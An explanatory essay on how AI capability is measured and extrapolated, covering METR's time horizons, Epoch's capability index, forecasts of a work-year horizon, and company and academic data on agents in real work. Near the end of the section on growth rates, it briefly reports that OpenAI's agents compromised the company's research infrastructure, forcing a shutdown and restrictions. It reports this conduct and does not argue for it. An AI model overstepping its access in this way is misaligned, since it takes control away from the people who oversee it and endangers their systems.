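In the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of 200 points is expected to take 76 percent of the points in a match, and one with a lead of 800 is expected to take 99 percent. The scale has no upper limit, but if a machine wins every game against people, those games can't show whether its lead is 1,000 points or 3,000. Testers then have to estimate the lead through a chain of machines, each of which sometimes loses to the next. A high rating also reflects results against typical opponents, so an amateur who knows the right trick may still win, as happened to the Go program KataGo. Outside games, contests usually need judges, who may not recognize the better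 argument or design.

Predictions can be scored against what happens, without a judge. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an AI system gives an event a 90 percent chance, an expert gives it 70 percent, and the event occurs, the system scores 0.01 and the expert 0.09. If the questions are about the future, no model can have seen the answers in training, and the people writing the questions don't need to know them. But chance limits how well any forecaster can do. On the toss of a fair coin, nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 in the long run, so a superintelligence would do no better than a person who always answered 50 percent. Testers would have to choose questions where better reasoning could improve the forecast,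 and then wait for the events.

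## What a capability trend establishes and how far it can be extended

Besides saturating at the high end, a benchmark can't separate a bad model from a terrible one when both score zero. Epoch AI points out that no single benchmark can therefore show whether progress over a long period is speeding up or slowing down. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, gets around this by rating the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, which puts tasks of a few seconds and a few days on one scale. Epoch instead combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

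*How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that enthusiasts cite METR's famous chart as a sign that AGI is close, while some safety advocates cite it as a sign that catastrophe is close. The article adds that the chart's tasks come only from programming and AI research. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, thinks people are "reading too much into the graph".

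### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours may finish a 16-hour task in twenty minutes, and it will fail at tasks of that length about half the time.

To find a horizon, METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks and gives each task the average time of those who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks. They mostly succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S, to the results. One way to write it is:

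chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of t, on an axis where each equal step doubles the task length.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus puts the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at about 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80 percent horizon at only about 4 hours. A curve with b = 1 passes through both points and gives a rough estimate of the model's horizons at other success rates.

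| Chance that the model succeeds | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

Only the 50 and 80 percent rows come from METR's measurements. The others follow from the curve, and the real model could do better or worse.

METR then plots the horizons of the most capable models against their release dates, again on a logarithmic scale, and draws a straight line through them. On that scale a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values for the 50 percent horizon:

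| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. METR fits its trend line to all the leading models rather than two at a time, but its estimate also depends on the line's start date. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which it rounds to seven months, and noted that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

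The newest points are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months, and if it were 66, it would be 2.1 months. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was so uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR (2026) called the task set nearly saturated in its February progress report, before Mythos Preview came out.

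The human times are another source of error. METR treats each average as exact, although some come from very few attempts, and it had to estimate the times for tasks that nobody completed. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, since an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double.

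This answers much of Nathan Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people were unusually fast on every task, the horizons would be wrong but the trend would still be right. The trend would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR. Suppose the chart shows five doublings in 18 months, but the people who did the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who did the shortest. If everyone had worked at the same speed, the chart would have shown six doublings, one every 3 months instead of every 3.6.

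### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

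For the new long tasks, METR understandably relies on estimates of how long people would need, because timing several engineers on a job of many weeks would be slow and expensive. But the part of the chart that matters most for extrapolation now depends most on guesses about human speed, and this is where the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would distort the trend.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and offer no quick feedback on the quality of the work. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

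Press accounts disagree about the test designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. The quoted ratings are probably the better guide because they are METR's own words. They may also be compatible with the finding that no design was useful, if a design could be just good enough to pass but still not worth using. So the best models seem to be close to METR's minimum standard for this kind of work, after a year of clear improvement.

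Two verbal ratings a year apart show a direction but not a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models do worse on them.

Programming should be ahead for a known reason. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It works best on verifiable tasks such as code and mathematics. By contrast, a choice of research direction may take a year to show results, and by then it is hard to tell which decision produced them.

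METR's original paper of March 2025 showed the same weakness. It scored tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work harder than a test, and Witkin points out that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. This suggests that a horizon measured on tidy tasks has always overstated what models could do with messy ones, though those models are too old for the figure to show what current models can do. Research inside AI companies is messier still, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

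### How Epoch puts many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more fields than METR's chart. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them, according to Epoch AI. The method assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A computer then searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores:

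expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose the slopes are all 1 and Epoch sets an easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. An old model that scores 50 percent on it has a capability of 0. A later model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, and 12 percent on a hard one, which puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 4. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 4. That is 4 units ahead of the old model, although the two share no test. The comparison depends on the middle model, and an error in its scores would shift every estimate derived from them.

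The units are arbitrary. The expected scores would stay the same if Epoch added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, or if it doubled all those numbers and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius assigned values to the freezing and boiling points of water. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that only the distance between two models is meaningful. Old scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models and recalculates.

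An IQ of 100 marks the average person, but an ECI of 100 isn't tied to human performance. Epoch could calculate a human score by having people take the benchmarks, but the result would depend on who took them, since few people could do both the mathematics and the law. The index also has no score for superintelligence, because it can't distinguish between capabilities above the level its benchmarks can measure. Once a model answers every question correctly, any sufficiently high capability fits the data equally well.

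The index can be used to compare rates of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature have improved by 6 points a year. A related analysis by Epoch AI finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. The dates differ because the individual scores are uncertain. The interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 5 points wide, which is about four months of progress at the faster rate.

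Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated, all in fields where a computer can check the answers. It warns that the finding may not hold outside programming and mathematics.

The index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially, but they appear to describe the same progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR finds. Whether AI progress looks "linear" or "exponential" therefore often depends on which measure is used. Neither description shows how much more useful a model has become, let alone how much more intelligent.

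### Seven doublings to a year of work

The simplest forecast extends the past trend line. Epoch AI does this with its own index and calls the result naive, but it is a good starting point because its assumptions are easy to see.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or about seven doublings. If the trend continues from early 2026, a model would reach a work-year in 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling, in the first half of 2028, or in 49 months at seven months per doubling, in 2030. Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September 2026 leaves 5.6 doublings, which at the faster rate also leads to the first half of 2028.

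The answer depends on the success rate as well as the pace. The last row of the table uses Genewein and colleagues' standard for artificial superintelligence, under which a system must outperform tens of thousands of experts working on a problem for ten years. With 20,000 experts, that is 400 million hours of work.

| Starting horizon | Success rate | Target | Doublings | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
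|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | One work-year | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| 4 hours | 80% | One work-year | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 minutes | 99% | One work-year | 13.6 | 49 | 95 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 20,000 experts for ten years | 24.6 | 88 | 172 |

Marcus's main objection to METR's chart is that 50 percent is a low bar for systems whose weak point has always been reliability, and he would like to see results at 95 or 99 percent. He is right that a program that fails half the time shouldn't be trusted with work like a company's accounts. But if the success curve keeps its shape, raising the bar from 50 to 99 percent delays the projected date of a work-year horizon by only two to four years. Even Witkin, who thinks very little of the chart, accepts that the 80 percent horizon has improved at a similar rate. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the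 length of task a model can do dependably, but it does little to undermine the claim that there is a trend. The objection would be stronger if the last few percent of reliability turned out to be much harder to achieve than the curve implies, as often happens in engineering.

### Why a longer horizon is not superintelligence

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so its chart can include only tasks that people can do. A proof that no mathematician would ever find has no completion time in human hours, so it can't be placed on the chart. A horizon of 2,000 hours would mean that a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled programmer a year. That would change the software industry and probably much else, but a person could still do those tasks.

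A good engineer who notices her mistakes and corrects them can finish a job of almost any length, given enough time. By METR's measure her time horizon is practically unlimited, but she is not a superintelligence. An AI system could have an unlimited horizon and still be only as good at programming as she is.

Long tasks are not always hard. Filling in 5,000 forms takes weeks but requires no great intellect. Long programming tasks are difficult for a model partly because they give it more chances to go wrong. If a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, halving that chance doubles its horizon. Its horizon could grow from 16 hours to a work-year because it makes fewer mistakes, without the model ever having a better idea than the people who set the task.

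The last row of the table seems to avoid this problem, because no individual could do 400 million hours of work. Read literally, it shows AI reaching Genewein and colleagues' standard between 2033 and 2040. But METR times individuals, and nobody knows how to convert a large team's work into hours for one person. Most of what 20,000 experts do in ten years consists of separate jobs that each take a few weeks or months. The rest is deciding which jobs are worth doing, which is a matter of judgment, and METR has only two verbal ratings of judgment and no trend line. The standard also requires a solution in perhaps a tenth of the experts' time, and the horizon does not measure how fast a model works.

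Speed may be the best reason to think a long horizon would matter for superintelligence. A model that could do a year of an engineer's work in a day would have what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, though only in one field. To measure this across fields, METR would need to report how long both the model and the person took on tasks in law, medicine and management as well as engineering. Marcus offers an easier test of breadth, which is to show a model a new two-hour film and see whether it can sensibly discuss the plot.

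### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

All of these forecasts assume that the line stays straight. Many things that grow exponentially at first slow down later because something runs out, as bacteria do when they have eaten most of the sugar in a dish. Their numbers follow a logistic curve, here plotted against time rather than task length. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double at the same pace, but one keeps doubling forever while the other can never exceed 1,000.

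| Doublings of the first quantity | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five doublings, exponential growth and growth that levels off at 1,000 times the starting value differ by only 3 percent. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice the lower end of its confidence interval, so a 3 percent gap would be too small to detect. The two curves differ by a factor of two only after about ten doublings, when the limited quantity has reached half its ceiling. A researcher with data up to the fifth doubling could fit a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 or a billion times the starting value about equally well.

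People who predict a ceiling and people who deny one should both expect a straight line up to now, so both need evidence from outside the trend. Cost could impose a ceiling. If each doubling of the horizon also required twice the spending, seven more doublings would multiply the bill by 128, which no company could pay for long. A physical limit on intelligence could also impose one, but Genewein and colleagues found no such limit near the human level.

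The trend could also steepen. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study she did not take part in, although she works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) summarizes the study's finding as progress at very roughly twice the pace of previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

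A small change in how long each doubling takes can produce very different forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes either 10 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 10 percent more.

| Each doubling takes | Time for three doublings | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 9.8 months | 19 months |
| The same | 10.8 months | 25 months |
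| 10% more than the last | 11.9 months | 34 months |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest forecasts are only about two months apart, which is too little to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. After seven, they are 15 months apart. If the doubling time kept shrinking, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, since a competent engineer's is practically infinite too, but it would not make the system infinitely intelligent.

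The best-fitting curve can depend on which models the data include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. When unreleased models are included, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Those scores come from Anthropic's own version of the capability index, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from public data, noting that Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on the ECI, which covers more than software.

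Data used to measure how fast the technology is advancing should include unreleased models. But if a company starts reporting them partway through the series, its recent progress will look faster than it was unless it also adds the unreleased models from earlier years, since those were also ahead of the public models of their time.

### The record of predicted slowdowns

AI progress has continued despite years of predictions that it was about to stall. Since GPT-3.5 in 2022, the horizon has gone from 30 seconds to about 40 hours, an increase of nearly 5,000 times, or a little over twelve doublings. People who extended the trend made better forecasts than those who expected it to flatten, and even the forecasts that extended it were too cautious. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best model of September 2026 should have had a horizon of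 about 11 hours, but GPT-6 Astra's was over three times as long. METR changed its tasks in between, but the gap is large for that change to explain.

It is hard to say how much confidence this record deserves. One crude method assumes that the present is a random point in the whole run of doublings. After twelve doublings, the chance of at least seven more is then 12 / (12 + 7), or 63 percent. The method ignores everything known about computers, and a longer history would raise the figure. It is still a useful check against too much or too little confidence, because it suggests that twelve doublings make seven more fairly likely but far from certain. For the 24.6 doublings in the last row of the earlier table, the same method gives 33 percent.

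Some predictions of a slowdown were reasonable. People have mocked Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" ever since it appeared. He replies that it was about the limits of pure scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more text. Some data that OpenAI published in November partly support him. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. Perplexity applies to the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

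*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the switch to reasoning models. Improvement in the first stage resumed with GPT-5.3 and has since been very rapid. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. If the graph is right, though, one method did stall for long enough to fit Marcus's argument, and the horizon kept doubling because another method took over.

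That history supports the expectation that the trend will continue, since a large and rich industry looks for a new method whenever an old one stops producing gains. But the expectation depends on the industry continuing to find new methods, and nobody could have predicted the arrival of reasoning models from the ECI in early 2024. The index was rising by about 8 points a year, so extending the trend for two years would have predicted a gain of about 16 points. The actual gain was nearly twice that. The next surprise could just as well be a slowdown, if an old method stops working and no replacement is ready for several years.

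Nobody has ever been able to tell from the numbers in the record which abilities would come with them. Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's perplexity graph that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". METR's chart has the same limitation. Someone who knew in 2023 that the horizon would reach a work week by late 2026 could not have predicted from this that models would by then be strong at code and mathematics but still worse than people at grading a philosophical argument.

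## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most jobs. Models now do a great deal of useful work, but there could still be a similar gap between the results on METR's chart and performance in real jobs, because METR can only use tasks it knows how to score. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own staff give them.

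### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), uses these figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times longer, and 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

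The 6- and 9-hour figures are less reliable than they look because Naam gets them from the rule of thumb that converts ECI scores into time horizons, so any error in that rule affects the gap. The longest 80 percent horizon he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gap between the benchmark horizon and OpenAI's 16 minutes would be a factor of 15 instead of 33. But Mythos Preview dates from early 2026 and OpenAI's figure from October, so 15 is probably too low.

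Google's model Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9 percent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. But on tasks that Google's staff set, agents reached a similar success rate only when the work would have taken a person nine minutes.

Google also reports that Argon agents are helping to move large programs, some with more than 800,000 lines, into the programming language Rust. This could be consistent with a nine-minute limit, because engineers can break such a job into thousands of small pieces, test each one and throw away the failures. Google also chose which successes to describe, whereas the nine-minute figure also reflects failures.

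### How the companies counted

In its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, which it grouped by the estimated time each would take a person. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These exclusions probably make the agents' measured success rate slightly too high, since tasks with clear outcomes are often easier to get right.

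That post counted a task as successful even if the researcher stepped in to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI instead reported the rate of success without help. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own summary with two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

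| Task at OpenAI | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that watches a training run for hours may have little to do except notice when something goes wrong, so the length of a task seems a poor guide to its difficulty in this setting. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates for broader categories between August and October of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

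Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and says people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

### How much of the gap the objections explain

Most of METR's human times come from skilled programmers who had never seen the code. A researcher who wrote the code might make a repair in ten minutes that would take a newcomer 100 minutes. Naam accepts an estimate that experts can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, and a tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33 to 3.3. METR's March 2025 paper supports a correction of about this size. On a few repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, which would leave a gap of 1.8 to 6.6.

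So the speed of insiders could explain most of the difference, if OpenAI's task lengths are insiders' times. But OpenAI describes them as estimates of how long "a human" would take. If the estimates reflect an ordinary programmer instead of the researcher who made the request, dividing by 10 makes the difference look smaller than it is.

Ambiguous requests shorten the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon, because the higher standard leaves less room for failure. Suppose one in ten of researchers' requests were impossible, perhaps because the data they mention doesn't exist. To succeed at 80 percent of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed at 89 percent of the possible ones. On the success curve used earlier for Mythos Preview, this halves the 80 percent horizon but shortens the 50 percent horizon by only a fifth. If two in ten requests were impossible, only a perfect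 agent would reach 80 percent, even on one-minute tasks. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for impossible requests, so halving the gap again would count them twice.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and it is hard to know whether this raises or lowers the success rate. They may delegate jobs they expect agents to do well, which raises it, or jobs they are stuck on themselves, which lowers it. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain some of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if researchers split their requests equally between monitoring runs and writing code for finished models, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 52 percent. A 70–30 split would raise it to 63 percent without any improvement in the agents.

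METR faces a version of the same problem. When it added tasks to its test in January, it concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. A time horizon is always specific to the set of tasks used to measure it, so neither 16 minutes nor 9 hours is the length of task that AI can do in general.

A further objection is that agents can be very useful without finishing anything alone. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, an agent succeeds 35 percent of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. A researcher who always tries the agent first, and does the job herself when it fails, spends 4.4 hours on average. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. If checking took two and a half hours, the average would rise to 6.4 hours, longer than doing the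 task without the agent.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents worth using. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Attendance has fallen this year at the office hours several teams hold for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In a survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. The survey is the weakest of this evidence. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

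This objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks Naam's figures show that agents are nearly useless. According to thezvi, METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the faster progress it found at Anthropic. AI can give that help even if it can complete only short tasks on its own. But the objection explains little of the gap, because METR's time horizons also measure what models do without help.

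### Level or rate of growth

If insiders are ten times as fast on every task, that changes the level of METR's trend but not its growth rate. Naam also disputes the growth rate, arguing that OpenAI's horizon on real work at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the March and October rates then gives these horizons:

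| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50 percent success, the time horizon for real work doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The benchmarks imply a somewhat faster pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. By Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 3.7 months.

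At 80 percent success, progress looks about four times slower than at 50 percent. This estimate is fragile because it extends the curve well beyond the two success rates it uses. If OpenAI's 46 percent had been 45 or 47, the October horizon at 80 percent success would have been 12 or 21 minutes, while the 50 percent horizon would have stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 hours. Naam had a monthly series, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

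The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. Length can't explain failures on tasks that take a quarter of an hour. Missing information, unclear instructions and broken tools are more likely causes. If a fixed share of requests were impossible for any agent to fulfil, success on short tasks would level off below 100% while success on long tasks kept rising. A curve fitted without allowing for that limit would become flatter, as this one did.

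Disruptions at OpenAI may also have made its agents' work harder during the months Naam examined, although no one has measured the effect. On July 20 the company shut down the service it used to run training jobs after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. From August 7 it confined Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI says teams had to reconfigure their workflows.

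Closing the 33-fold gap would take about five doublings. If agents' performance on real work improves at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach the benchmark-based estimate of nine hours in about a year and a half. At one doubling every 19 months, that would take nearly eight years.

### Pull requests, releases and freelance projects

Outside the AI laboratories, researchers have mostly studied output rather than task length. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. Pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline. That figure is apparently per developer, since the company's total volume grew 3.1 times. By the end, AI wrote about 90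 percent of the pull requests.

The number of people reviewing the code grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review, but the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones took 22 percent longer from start to finish.

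The study offers some evidence that quality did not collapse. Changes that undid earlier ones rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the company undid a smaller proportion of its work. This measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, and there may be more of those now that fewer people read the code. The count of pull requests can also mislead, because developers who are told to double it can do so by splitting each change into two.

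Releases are harder to inflate than coding activity, because each one is a finished version of the software that users can install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, so most of the extra code evidently did not lead to extra releases.

These studies cover software, where models are strongest. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, with the original instructions and files. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent's work met this standard on 2.5 percent of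 the projects.

The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. GPT-5, the leading model on METR's chart at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of about 3 hours. On the success curve from the previous section, such a model would have a 21 percent chance of completing an 11.5-hour task. Agents did far worse, partly because many projects needed video, drawings or three-dimensional models, which METR's tasks don't require. So in 2025, a horizon measured on software tasks was a poor predictor of how agents would do at paid work in general. The launch result can't show how GPT-6 Astra would do, and newer agents have already scored higher.

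### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on work where nobody knows the right answer in advance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by two of them, describes the method. An agent "shadows" a study that people have finished but not published, so it can't have seen the results in training or find them online. The team got the main research questions of two AI papers from their authors and gave each question to an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

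The two rejections prove little by themselves. Leading AI conferences reject about three quarters of the papers people submit, so two human papers picked at random would both be rejected more than half the time. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

The agents' logs are more informative, and the team spent over a hundred hours analyzing them. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

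Some of these faults look easy to fix, since a better harness could keep an agent to its page limit or make it spend its budget. It is harder to get an agent to judge whether an idea has failed or only needs a better test. METR found a similar weakness when it had models design tests for AI systems. The two-case experiment predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better, but repeating it would give too few cases to measure an improvement.

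### Capability without a boom

The workplace data suggest that the benchmark gains are not just an artifact of testing. OpenAI's researchers did not write their requests to resemble a benchmark, and agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour requests doubled in seven months. Changes in how the researchers delegated work could explain some of that increase but probably not all of it, since success rose even more steeply on the longer tasks.

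The same data count against the claim that present systems are superintelligent, or even generally capable at a human level. A colleague who failed at one in five 15-minute tasks would need constant supervision, and the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing is useful in nearly every profession. Almost all of the recent evidence comes from software and AI research, and nobody has published comparable figures for law or management. But agents are uneven even where companies have trained them hardest, so there is little reason to assume they are more reliable in those other fields.

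Small economic effects don't show that AI lacks great capability, though people often argue that they do. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours of work, 36 of them coding, and AI made the coding 2.8 times as fast. The coding would then take 13 hours and the release 77, so a team could publish 30 percent more releases, which is the increase Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. (The 36 hours are chosen to match their result.) If the AI wrote perfect code instantly, each release would still take 64 hours, and releases would rise by only 56 percent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. An economist who saw a 56 percent increase could not tell from it whether the AI was as good at programming as the best human or far better.

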